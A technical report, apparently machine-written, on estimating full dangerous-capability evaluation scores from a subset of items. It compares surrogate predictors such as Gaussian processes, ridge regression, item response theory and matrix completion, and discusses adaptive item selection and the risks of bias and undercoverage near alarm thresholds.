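# Predicting capability evaluation results from a subset of items, and what the accuracy estimates can certify

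## A costly evaluation seen as an expensive function

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that could cause serious harm in the wrong hands, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. AI developers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run these evaluations before a model is released. A full evaluation can be slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to run part of it and predict the rest. Engineers have long done much the same with slow computer simulations, using fast statistical predictors called surrogates. Whether surrogates are safe to use for capability evaluations depends on how accurate their predictions are, and on whether anyone can measure that accuracy without running the full evaluation.

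An evaluation consists of items, which are separate tasks or questions. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a fairly typical one. Before releasing CWM, a model for writing code, Meta tested it on the 40 challenges of Cybench, a public collection of hacking puzzles from past competitions. CWM worked as an agent, which means it took many steps on each puzzle, writing commands for a computer to execute and reading the results. It had ten attempts, or trials, at each puzzle, with 15 minutes per trial, so testing one model on this suite (the complete, fixed set of items) took 400 trials. Meta counted a puzzle as solved if at least one of the ten trials succeeded. CWM solved 10 of the 40, and three other open models solved between 7 and 11.

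Evaluators usually want to know whether a model has crossed a threshold, a level of ability at which its developer will want stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it did not reach the next threshold, which is replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Both companies define their thresholds in words, so anyone using a test score has to decide which number counts as a warning.

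### What a full run costs

Most public cost figures come from ordinary agent benchmarks. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The average was less than $2 a run, but costs varied widely. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) examined the leaderboard's records after it had grown to 242 evaluations costing about $46,000 in total. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real bugs in software projects, the median cost of running the leaderboard's 50 tasks once was $163. The cost per task ranged from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1 on a high reasoning setting. The most expensive single run of GAIA, a 165-task test of general assistance, cost $2,829.

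Those models are old, and newer ones are not reliably cheaper to test. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) gave agents long tasks in AI research and engineering during June and July 2026, and the mean cost per task ranged from 3.90 dollars for LongCat-2.0 to 89.90 dollars for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 came close to Opus 4.7's score at 16.50 dollars per task. The cost of an evaluation therefore depends heavily on the model being tested, and evaluators of dangerous capabilities can't choose models by how cheap they are to test.

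The 40,000 dollars spent on the leaderboard also paid for only one attempt at most tasks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face site, calculates that eight attempts at every task would raise the total to roughly 320,000 dollars. It puts the cost of evaluating one agent on PaperBench, where agents must replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, at about 9,500 dollars.

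According to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the evaluation institute AISI, an attempt at a hacking task with a cap of 50 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) cost about 10 dollars on average and always less than 60. Irregular, a company that ran its own tests alongside, paid under a dollar per attempt on easier challenges and close to 100 on a few of the hardest. AISI attributes the expense to scale, because a reliable estimate takes many tasks and several repeats of each. In *SecProbe* (2026), which tests coding agents on security flaws, running 353 tasks with nine models and two harnesses (the software that hands a model its tools and runs its commands) takes 6,354 attempts and costs about 5,000 dollars in all.

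Giving the model fewer tokens per attempt is a bad way to reduce the compute an evaluation needs, because a low cap lowers the measured score and cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for safety. AISI found that models solved about 8 per cent of its hacking tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, while faster releases leave less time to run them. The remaining ways to reduce compute are to use fewer items or run fewer trials per item.

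These sums are probably not prohibitive for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on training a model. Ten attempts at each of 200 hacking tasks cost 20,000 dollars at AISI's average of 10 dollars per attempt. But the developer pays again for each new version of the model and each new set of tools or prompts, and *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that thorough and timely evaluation costs perhaps millions of dollars a year. Costs become prohibitive sooner for outside evaluators. The Hugging Face article argues that academic groups, safety institutes and journalists are now limited by money before technical skill.

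### Surrogates, from wings to evaluation suites

Suppose an engineer wants to know the average drag on a new wing over 500 combinations of speed, altitude and angle at which the aircraft will fly. A simulator can compute the drag for any one combination in a day. The engineer cannot wait 500 days, and instead proceeds in three steps.

1. Choose the runs. The engineer picks perhaps 30 of the 500 combinations, spread out so that no large region of speeds or angles goes unexplored.
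2. Fit the predictor. The engineer fits a surrogate to the 30 results, a formula that gives an estimated drag for any other combination in a fraction of a second.
3. Appraise its accuracy. The engineer compares the surrogate's predictions with results that it has not used, for instance from a few extra simulations.

If the surrogate does badly in the third step, the engineer simulates more combinations. If it does well, the engineer averages over all 500 combinations, using the simulator's result where there is one and the surrogate's prediction everywhere else. The third step is the least settled because engineers don't agree on the best way to estimate a surrogate's accuracy.

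Other engineers use surrogates to find the single best design, so the surrogate mainly needs to be accurate near that design. When the goal is to estimate an average, overestimates of drag at some speeds largely cancel underestimates at others. But if the surrogate overestimates drag by a small amount at every speed, the average is too high by that amount.

A simulator is a mathematical function because it gives an output for each input. An evaluation of one model is also a function, with items as inputs and scores as outputs. The parts correspond as follows.

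| Slow simulator | Evaluation of one AI model |
|---|---|
| One input (a speed, an altitude, an angle) | One item |
| The simulator's output for that input (drag) | The item score |
| All 500 combinations | The suite |
| The average over all combinations | The full-suite score |
| Surrogate for the runs not carried out | Predictor of the scores on unrun items |

The match is imperfect in two ways. First, speeds and angles are numbers, and a small change in angle usually means a small change in drag, so the engineer's surrogate can interpolate between neighbours. There is no obvious distance between a puzzle about breaking a cipher and one about a faulty website. Instead, evaluators often have a record of how earlier AI models did on every item. These earlier models are the source models, and the new one, which the evaluator runs on only some items, is the target model. Second, many simulators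 always give the same output for the same input, so repeating a run wastes money, whereas an AI agent can solve a puzzle on one attempt and fail it on the next.

### The full-suite score and its two sources of error

Number the items from 1 to $N$, and let $Y_j$ be the target model's score on item $j$, between 0 and 1. The full-suite score is the mean of the $N$ item scores:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} Y_j$$

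Ndzomga uses the same definition, with $Y_j$ as the fraction of trials in which the agent solved the task. Under Meta's rule for Cybench, $Y_j$ is 1 if any of ten attempts succeeded and 0 otherwise. Either rule works as long as the evaluator fixes it beforehand, along with the tools, the time limit, the token cap and the number of trials, because changing any of these makes $S$ a different quantity.

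From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a suite has 200 hacking tasks. The model attempts each task once, scoring 1 if it solves the task and 0 if it fails. The evaluator can run only 40 of the tasks. The alarm threshold is a full-suite score of 20 per cent, or 40 tasks solved out of 200 (it is a coincidence that this equals the number of tasks the evaluator can run). The suite size is realistic, since *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind AISI's tool for ending evaluations early, treats 200 items with ten repeats as representative.

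Suppose the evaluator picks the 40 tasks at random and the model solves 6 of them, or 15 per cent. If the model would fail all of the 160 tasks that weren't run, its full-suite score is 6 out of 200, or 3 per cent. If it would solve them all, the score is 83 per cent. This range is the error from unrun items, and any narrower range depends on an argument about the missing results. Random selection provides one, because it makes a very unrepresentative set of 40 unlikely, and a surrogate provides another. The error shrinks as the evaluator runs more items and disappears when all 200 are done.

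Running the full suite does not remove trial noise. Suppose two models each solve 20 per cent of a 200-task suite on average. Model A always solves the same 40 tasks and fails the other 160, so every full run gives exactly 20 per cent. Model B has an even chance on 80 tasks and no chance on the rest. Its score varies between full runs with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 2.2 percentage points, so it would not be unusual for it to score 17 per cent one week and 22 the next. Averaging ten attempts per task would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.7 points. An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between running new tasks and repeating old ones, and the right choice depends on whether the target model is more like A or B.

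In its report, Meta identifies two similar sources of uncertainty in its chemistry and biology tests, the limited set of questions and the variation between repeats, and notes that its confidence intervals combine them. The first is broader than the error from unrun items because it comes from using a limited list of questions to represent a much larger space of problems. Neither running the whole list nor using a surrogate for it reduces that uncertainty.

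Four statistical terms describe how good an estimate of $S$ is. All four concern what would happen if the evaluator repeated the whole procedure many times.

Bias is the average error over those repetitions, and variance measures how much the estimates scatter from one repetition to the next. An evaluator who always ran the 40 shortest tasks would probably overestimate $S$ every time, because short tasks tend to be easier. Since the tasks never change, the estimates would differ only through trial noise and could look stable while being 15 points too high. If the evaluator instead drew a new random sample of 40 tasks each time, the bias would be zero and the variance considerable.

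A confidence interval is a range around the estimate, computed from the data by a rule that should capture the true value in a stated share of repetitions, commonly 95 per cent. For a random sample of $n$ items out of $N$, the usual rule goes about two standard errors to each side of the estimate, where the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\frac{s^2}{n}}$$

and $s^2$ is the variance of the item scores in the sample. With 6 solved out of 40 the standard error is about 5 points, and the interval runs from roughly 5 to 25 per cent. The alarm threshold lies inside it. In fact a model that would solve exactly 40 of the 200 tasks, enough to set off the alarm, would solve six or fewer of a random 40 about a quarter of the time.

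Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true value. It is a property of the method, so it cannot be determined from a single interval. Where a missed alarm is the main worry, a method with nominal coverage of 95 per cent but actual coverage of 70 is worse than one with wider intervals that achieve their nominal coverage. Surrogates carry a risk of this shortfall. A surrogate can reduce the variance because it adds information about the 160 tasks that the target model never attempted. It can also introduce bias if tasks that were hard for the source models are easy for the target, and an interval that ignores the bias will be narrow but centred on the wrong value.

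### The literature on shortened benchmarks

Research on shortening AI benchmarks has grown quickly. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) surveys 119 papers that had appeared by August 2026, most of them since 2024. It describes their common goal as a partial evaluation that costs less than the full one and gives a result within a chosen tolerance of the full result. That result may be a score or a ranking of models, and much of the literature's success is with rankings.

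Very little of this literature concerns dangerous capabilities. Of the 119 papers in the survey's catalogue, six have a safety or security label, nine have an agent label, and one of these has both. Four of the six safety or security papers reduce the use of human reviewers or automated judges but not the number of model runs.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest work to the present problem. It shortened six safety benchmarks by choosing each model's questions based on its earlier answers, and cut costs by at least 80 per cent wherever the short version closely reproduced the full ranking (a rank correlation above 0.90). Only one of the six, the 1,273-question multiple-choice biology part of WMDP, tests hazardous knowledge. The other five mostly test whether a model behaves safely. An accurate ranking also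 isn't enough to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a short test could rank ten models perfectly while scoring each one five points too low.

Reductions have so far been smaller for agent tasks. Ndzomga's method removes between 44 and 70 per cent of the tasks in agent benchmarks and keeps the rankings largely intact. The hypothetical evaluator has the more demanding goal of removing 80 per cent, running only 40 tasks out of 200, and still estimating the score itself accurately.

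A shortage of data may partly explain the gap. AISI notes that methods for picking the most informative tasks typically need a bank of tasks of known difficulty, which new or safety-critical benchmarks may not have. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, builds such a bank, with 3,773 four-choice questions. However, its difficulty ratings come from the answers of only 12 models, too few to estimate anything about a question beyond its difficulty.

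## Predictors that fill in the items not run

The Gaussian process is the standard surrogate for a slow simulator. It predicts the output for an untried input from the outputs already computed, giving most weight to nearby inputs, and provides a standard deviation for each prediction. Evaluators of AI models rarely use it in its original form, but most of the predictors they do use resemble it, and its equations make it easier to see what those predictors assume.

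### The Gaussian process

Take the engineer's wing again, and vary only the angle $x$. Before running any simulation, the engineer assumes that the drags at any set of angles follow a joint normal distribution, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$. A function known as the kernel gives the covariance between the drags at two angles. A common choice is

$$k(x,x') = \tau^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

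where the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly the correlation fades as the angles move apart. The kernel holds nearly all of the engineer's assumptions: similar angles give similar drag, the curve is very smooth, and the same length scale applies everywhere.

Now let $\mathbf{y}$ be the list of simulated results, $K$ the matrix of covariances between the simulated angles, and $\mathbf{k}(x)$ the list of covariances between those angles and a new angle $x$. The predictive mean and variance at $x$ are

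$$\mu(x) = m + \mathbf{k}(x)^\top K^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-m), \qquad \sigma^2(x) = \tau^2 - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$$

If repeated runs at the same angle give different results, the engineer adds the variance of that noise to the diagonal of $K$.

Suppose that $m$ is 50 units of drag, $\tau$ is 10 units and $\ell$ is 2 degrees. The simulator gives 40 at 0 degrees, 44 at 2 degrees and 56 at 4 degrees. At 3 degrees the formula gives the three results weights of −0.15, 0.68 and 0.49. The results lie 10 below, 6 below and 6 above the assumed mean, so the prediction is

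$$50 + (-0.15)(-10) + (0.68)(-6) + (0.49)(6) \approx 50.4$$

with a standard deviation of 1.3. At 10 degrees, well outside the simulated range, the prediction is 50.1 with a standard deviation of 10. The surrogate has gone back to the values that the engineer assumed at the start, even though drag was climbing by 6 units per degree at the last two points. *Gaussian Process Regression*, a textbook chapter, describes this as typical. Its author doesn't trust predictions far outside the data, but notes that they at least fail in a predictable way, whereas a fitted polynomial can go anywhere.

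The variance formula does not include the results $\mathbf{y}$. If the simulator had given 90 at 2 degrees instead of 44, the standard deviation at 3 degrees would still be 1.3, unless the engineer also revised $\tau$ and $\ell$. The standard deviation measures how well the runs cover the range of angles, assuming the kernel is right, and does not test that assumption.

### Where the comparison with items strains

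Hacking tasks have no coordinates, so an evaluator who wants to use a Gaussian process has to create some, for example from text. Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, divided mathematics into 78 narrow skills, such as factoring expressions, and used a language model to write about 109 tasks for each. They used a text encoder to turn each skill's description into 512 numbers, which they compressed to two. They fitted a Gaussian process to one AI model's scores, with those two numbers as the inputs.

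They had to assume that the model's score varies smoothly across this map. Their main check was that descriptions from the same area of mathematics land close together, but that doesn't show whether the scores vary smoothly. When they fitted the surrogate to the scores of OpenAI's o3-mini, though, its error on held-out skills fell as they added more skills.

Each of their data points was an average over many tasks, which makes smoothness much easier to achieve. For a model that solves half of its tasks, an average over 109 tasks has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, compared with 50 for a single pass-or-fail result. A Gaussian process also allows outputs of any value, so it can predict a score below 0 or above 1. Statisticians can fix that by passing the process through an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, but then the two formulas above no longer hold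 exactly, and each result still carries little information.

Items that look alike may also behave differently. For example, two tasks might use the same faulty login page, except that one adds a filter that blocks the usual attack. Their descriptions would be nearly identical, but many models would solve one and fail the other.

The alternative is to ignore the text and call two items similar if the source models did similarly on them. *SparseEval* (2026) codes each source model's answer as 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, and compares items by the cosine of the angle between their lists of answers. On this measure, many items in common benchmarks are close to duplicates. But the choice of measure matters a lot for hard items. Suppose 12 source models attempt two tasks, and one model solves only the first while another solves only the second. Because the other ten fail both, the cosine is 0.67,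 which looks like strong similarity, but the ordinary correlation between the two lists is −0.09.

### Predicting across items and predicting across models

These two ways of measuring similarity belong to two different kinds of prediction, which are easy to confuse because both estimate a full score from a partial run. In an example table, each row is an AI model and each column is an item. The source models' rows are complete, and the target model's row has 40 entries filled in and 160 blank.

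Within-model prediction uses only the target's own row and a description of every item. If the target solved the easier web tasks and failed the harder ones, the predictor fills in the remaining web tasks the same way, marking the easier ones as solved and the harder ones as failed. This method needs no source models, so it works on a suite that nobody has run before. It fails when the descriptions leave out whatever makes a task hard for the target.

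Cross-model prediction requires the source models' results on every item, but no description of the items. The predictor learns from these results how performance on the 40 chosen items relates to performance on the rest, then applies that relationship to the target model. It fails when the relationship is different for the target.

The effective sample size also differs. With 12 source models and 200 items, the evaluator has 2,400 results, but for cross-model prediction they provide only 12 examples of how a model's score on 40 items relates to its score on all 200. Adding items to the suite doesn't increase that number.

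### Anchor items and regression

*Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early cross-model method for language models. For classification tasks, the method records the probability that each source model assigns to the correct answer. It transforms these probabilities to stretch the scale near 0 and 1, then defines the distance between two items as one minus the correlation of their transformed values across source models. A clustering algorithm then picks a few items, called anchors, so that each remaining item is close to one of them.

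The evaluator can use the anchors in two ways. The simpler is to average the target's results on them, weighting each anchor by the share of the suite in its cluster. The other is to fit a straight line from each anchor to every item in its cluster and use these lines to predict the target's result on each item. In one example, Vivek and colleagues used 60 source models and ran the language model Falcon-7B on 30 of the 872 items in a sentiment test. The predicted answers matched the model's actual answers on 92 per cent of the other 842.

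They recommend using at least 10 source models and acknowledge that the method depends on them. The correlations they found among BERT models, an older type of language model, did not carry over well to other families. An agent's pass or fail on a hacking task also contains much less information than a probability, so their results probably overstate how well the method would work on such tasks.

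Ridge regression skips the unrun items and predicts the full-suite score directly. Let $C$ be the set of chosen items, $Y_{ij}$ the score of source model $i$ on item $j$, and $S_i$ that model's full-suite score. The prediction for the target is

$$\hat S = w_0 + \sum_{j \in C} w_j Y_j$$

and the weights are the ones that minimise

$$\sum_{i}\Big(S_i - w_0 - \sum_{j\in C} w_j Y_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j\in C} w_j^2$$

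A weight of 0.04 means that solving the item raises the predicted score by 4 points. The second term penalises large weights. It is needed because 40 chosen items and 30 source models give 41 unknowns and only 30 equations, so infinitely many sets of weights would fit the sources perfectly. The penalty selects a single set with small weights.

Ridge regression gives a success on one item the same value whatever else the model solved. Kernel ridge regression removes that restriction. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, used a kernel that makes the similarity between two models

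$$\kappa(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = (\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}+1)^2$$

where $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are the two models' lists of results on the chosen items. With pass-or-fail scores, $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}$ is the number of items that both models solved. If the target solved six items, a source model that solved five of the same six has a similarity of 36, and one that shares a single success has a similarity of 4. Squaring allows the prediction to depend on pairs of items, such as solving both a cipher and a web task.

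The predicted score is a weighted sum of these similarities, with weights $(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{S}$, where $K$ now holds the similarities between source models and $\mathbf{S}$ their full-suite scores. This is the mean of a Gaussian process with an assumed mean of zero and noise variance $\lambda$. Its inputs are now models instead of items, which solves the problem of missing coordinates because a model's results on the chosen items serve as its position. A target unlike every source model is therefore far from any data, like the wing at 10 degrees.

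Pairs of items seem to help mainly when scores are pass or fail. When items had finer-grained scores, such as success rates over repeated attempts, Bowyer and colleagues got better predictions without the squaring. This result is relevant to agent evaluations that run several trials per task.

### Item response theory and tinyBenchmarks

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who answered different questions. Its two-parameter version gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each item a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$. The probability that the model solves the item is

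$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

A model with ability 0 has an 18 per cent chance of solving an item with difficulty 1 and discrimination 1.5. The chance rises to 50 per cent at ability 1 and 82 per cent at ability 2. If the discrimination were only 0.3, the chances at abilities 0 and 2 would be 43 and 57 per cent, so the result would be of little use in judging which model was stronger. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) points out that a curve this flat means that even some very able models failed the item, possibly because the item is faulty.

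The evaluator estimates each task's difficulty and discrimination from the source models' results, then holds those estimates fixed and finds the ability that best explains the target's 40 results. The formula then gives the probability that the target would solve each of the other 160 tasks. If those probabilities add up to 25 and the target solved 6 of the 40, the estimate is 31 tasks out of 200, or 15.5 per cent.

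With a single ability and positive discriminations, a stronger model must have a better chance on every item. That is a strong assumption for hacking, where one model may be good at ciphers and another at web attacks. Giving each model several abilities relaxes this assumption but requires estimating more parameters.

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, did this with 2 to 15 abilities per model, and their results drew wide attention to shortened benchmarks. They collected the results of 395 models on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and used three quarters of the models as sources. With 100 well-chosen questions, they estimated the other models' full scores with an average error of about 2 percentage points. They found similar errors on three other benchmarks, using about 100 questions for each component test. An estimate from 100 random questions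 would typically be about 4 points off for a model that scores 60 per cent, so their method roughly halved the error.

Their final estimate blends two others. One is a weighted average over anchor items, which they chose by clustering the items' fitted parameters. The other is the item-response estimate just described. They named the blend gp-IRT, where "gp" stands for "generalised performance" and has nothing to do with Gaussian processes. If $v$ is the variance of the anchor average and $b_0$ the estimated bias of the item-response estimate, the anchor average gets the weight

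$$\frac{b_0^2}{v+b_0^2}$$

so the blend relies on the target's raw results when the item-response model is inaccurate. But Maia Polo and colleagues estimate $b_0$ by splitting the source models into two groups and predicting one from the other. If the target is unlike the sources, the true bias may be much larger than $b_0$, and the blend will give the raw results too little weight.

The paper tested for this problem by using older models as sources and newer ones as targets, and the average error on MMLU stayed just under 2 points. It also warned that a rapid increase in capabilities could cause larger errors. In later tests, Bowyer and colleagues got smaller errors with kernel ridge regression unless source models were very scarce. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities are unlikely to have even 30 source models, and other researchers have argued that about 300 are too few to fit the item-response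 model well.

### Completing the table

Another approach treats the blank entries as missing values in the table and fills them in, much as a film service predicts ratings for films that a customer hasn't seen. The usual assumption is that the table has low rank, meaning that a few patterns account for most of it. With two patterns, the score of model $i$ on item $j$ is roughly

$$Y_{ij} \approx u_{i1}v_{j1} + u_{i2}v_{j2}$$

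where the $v$ values describe the item and the $u$ values describe the model. One pattern might reflect general skill and the other the difference between ciphers and web attacks. The algorithm puts rough guesses in the blanks, finds the best low-rank approximation to the whole table, replaces the guesses with the values from the approximation, and repeats until the numbers settle.

Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) used this method in *CollabEval* on five benchmarks, including the software-repair tasks of SWE-bench. In their example, a target resembles one source model on mathematics and another on creative writing. Neither source would predict the target well alone, but the completed table can draw on each in the area where it resembles the target. They also note that item response theory is close to a special case of this method, since it implies a low-rank table of log-odds (the logarithm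 of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), but not every low-rank table fits item response theory.

Results on individual items are harder to compress into a few patterns than scores on whole benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) finds that two patterns are effectively enough to describe a table with one column per benchmark. Fisch and colleagues needed up to 16 patterns to explain just over half of the variation in their item-level tables. Estimating 16 numbers for a new model from pass/fail results on 40 items would leave a lot of error. Fisch and colleagues use a random sample to correct the average error of the filled-in values.

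Completion is most attractive when the source models are missing some results, since ridge regression needs their results on every chosen item. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) introduces MatrixFormer, a neural network trained on artificial tables to fill in real ones. The paper reports that on two sparse tables of benchmark scores, with 15 benchmarks selected, MatrixFormer's error was 15 and 23 per cent lower than a kernel ridge method's.

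Gaps in public tables are not random, though. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* notes that popular models on popular benchmarks are over-represented, which violates an assumption behind the standard guarantees for table completion. The paper's stated aim is only to predict a model's approximate score, so that someone can decide whether to run the evaluation.

### Items that every source model failed

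Suppose every source model failed the same 60 of the 200 hacking tasks. These tasks probably matter most, because a new model that solves some of them can do something no earlier model could. A random selection of 40 tasks would include about 12 of them. Suppose the target solves 6 of those 12.

Ridge regression gives those six successes no weight. Every source model has a 0 in those columns, so their weights do not affect the fit, and the penalty sets them to exactly zero. Kernel ridge regression also ignores these successes, because the similarity between two models depends on the tasks that both solved, and no source model solved these six. Both methods would predict the same score if the target had failed all 12.

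Any cross-model predictor that uses only scores learns what a result on an item means by comparing the source models that passed the item with those that failed it. If every source model failed, the predictor can't make that comparison. Rules that choose items by how informative they were among the source models will also tend to leave these items out.

Other cross-model methods can give such an item some influence, but the influence comes from an assumption. In item response theory, the source results show only that the item is hard. The distribution that the evaluator assumed for difficulties determines whether the item's difficulty is 3 or 10 and how much a success raises the target's estimated ability. Clustering on pass-or-fail results is riskier still, because all 60 tasks have identical columns and could fall into one cluster with one anchor. The target's result on that task would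 then move the estimated full-suite score by 30 points.

Predictors that read the models' answers are a partial exception, because they can use differences between wrong answers. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, turn each model's answers into lists of numbers, place models with similar answers close together on a map, and predict the target's score from its neighbours' scores. With 16 questions from a medical exam, the average error was lower than that of the plain score on those questions (6.6 points against 8.7). With 64 questions from a mathematics benchmark, it was higher (7.0 points against 3.9).

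Helm and colleagues prove that their method beats the plain score, given enough source models, but the proof assumes that some source models will lie arbitrarily close to any target. That assumption can't hold for a target far stronger than all its predecessors.

### Predictors built from the items' content

An evaluator can also describe the items directly. In *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to rate each question from 0 to 5 on 16 demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the social sciences. They ran the target on a small, varied selection of questions and, for each demand, fitted a curve relating the target's chance of success to the rating. They added an invented failure at a rating of 20 to make the curves fall for hard questions. The prediction for an unrun question is the average of the chances given by the 16 curves, and the final estimate blends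 these predictions with a weighted average of the target's actual results.

This is within-model prediction, so it needs no source models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six tests with about 29,000 questions, Bean and colleagues ran 0.25 per cent of the questions, or roughly 70, and predicted full scores with an average error of 3.2 points. Rating an item 16 times also takes far less compute than running several earlier agents on it. The method would have less information in the hacking example, because the target solved 6 tasks out of 40 and all 16 curves would depend on those six successes.

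Agent tasks come with more material than the question. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predicted the difficulty of coding tasks from the problem statement, the surrounding code, the tests that check the answer and a reference solution. They first estimated each task's difficulty with a one-parameter version of item response theory, which drops the discrimination parameter, and then used ridge regression to predict those difficulties from the tasks' features. The approach combines the two kinds of prediction, because it uses other models' results to learn which features make a task hard, then uses those features to predict the difficulty of tasks that no model has tried.

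The predictions were scored by the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. On new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, predicting from each agent's average success rate alone scored 0.72. Using the tasks' features raised this to 0.84, and an item response theory model fitted to all the results, including those it was predicting, reached 0.95. Features from the problem statement alone gave 0.79, so the material beyond the problem statement helped on this benchmark. It made little difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

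Predictions were much weaker for a benchmark entirely absent from the training data. On SWE-bench Pro, the best version reached 0.70, compared with 0.91 for a fit to all the results. The method also needs an estimate of the agent's ability. Ge and colleagues can estimate it in advance for a new pairing of a known AI model with a known harness, but for an entirely new AI model the evaluator has to run some tasks first.

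Content is the only one of these sources that could separate the 60 unsolved hacking tasks into those just out of reach and those far beyond it. An evaluator usually has the reference solutions, and could count the steps in each or rate the expertise it requires. But the predictor would be hard to train, because the source models' results give no measured difficulty for any of the 60. The evaluator would have to extend a pattern learned from easier tasks to harder ones.

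## Choosing which items to run next

All of these predictors need some results from the target model, and their accuracy depends partly on which items the evaluator runs. With simple random sampling, every set of 40 tasks is equally likely to be chosen, regardless of what the evaluator knows about them. With a fixed subset, such as a set of anchor items, the evaluator uses that knowledge to choose 40 tasks in advance and gives the same 40 to every model. With a sequential design, which examiners call adaptive testing, the evaluator chooses each item based on the target's results so far, so a model that solves the first few tasks easily soon gets harder ones.

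The reason to adapt the subset to each model is that a task that separates two weak models may be trivial for a strong one, and a fixed subset has to work for both. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* includes a simulation of a model that improves steadily during training. In that simulation, the most informative questions on a common-sense test shifted from very easy at the start of training to very hard at the end.

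### The loop

A sequential design repeats a short cycle.

1. Run an initial sample. Afkanpour and colleagues started with two of their 78 mathematical skills, picked at random. An evaluator with a budget of 40 tasks might start with 10.
2. Fit the surrogate to the results so far.
3. Score every unrun item with an acquisition rule, a formula that estimates how useful the item's result would be.
4. Run the item with the highest score.
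5. Add the result, refit the surrogate and go back to step 3.
6. Stop when the budget runs out or the estimate is precise enough.

Step 4 accounts for nearly all the expense, since the other steps take a computer seconds. Step 6 needs care because repeatedly checking the results and stopping at a convenient moment can invalidate an ordinary confidence interval.

Many adaptive tests skip the initial sample and start by assuming that the model has average ability. If the target is a known AI model in a new harness, the evaluator could instead start from the ability that Ge and colleagues' method predicts.

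### Acquisition rules

The simplest rule spreads the runs evenly by choosing the item whose nearest already-run neighbour is farthest away. Engineers often choose their first simulations in a similar way. The rule requires a distance between items but no surrogate.

If the surrogate is a Gaussian process, the evaluator can next run the item with the largest predictive variance $\sigma^2(j)$, the one whose result is most uncertain. But the most uncertain items are often at the edges of the range, where their results help little in predicting the others.

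A third rule takes the other items into account. Let $U$ be the set of unrun items, $c_{jk}$ the surrogate's covariance between its errors on items $j$ and $k$, and $\nu$ the variance of the trial noise. Running item $j$ reduces the variance of item $k$ by $c_{jk}^2/(c_{jj}+\nu)$, so the average reduction is

$$\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{k\in U}\frac{c_{jk}^2}{c_{jj}+\nu}$$

and the rule selects the item for which this is largest.

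An evaluator who only wants the full-suite score can use a close relative of that formula. The variance of the full-suite score falls by

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\,\frac{\left(\sum_{k\in U} c_{jk}\right)^2}{c_{jj}+\nu}$$

when item $j$ is run. This formula adds the covariances before squaring, so positive and negative ones cancel.

Adaptive tests based on item response theory usually rely on Fisher information, which measures how much an item's result would narrow down the model's ability. For an item with discrimination $a_j$ and a probability $p_j$ that the model will solve it, the information is

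$$I_j = a_j^2\,p_j(1-p_j)$$

If all items have the same discrimination, an item's information is largest when $p_j$ is one half. Otherwise, discrimination can matter more than difficulty. For a model with ability 0, an item with difficulty 1 and discrimination 1.5 has an information of 0.34, even though the model has an 18 per cent chance of solving it. An item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.3 matches the model's ability, but its information is about 0.02.

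Selecting items by Fisher information favours those that the model has an even chance of solving, so a weak model and a strong one can both get about half the items right on an adaptive test. As *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out, the raw pass rate on the chosen items need not match the pass rate on the full benchmark.

### One pool, four different choices

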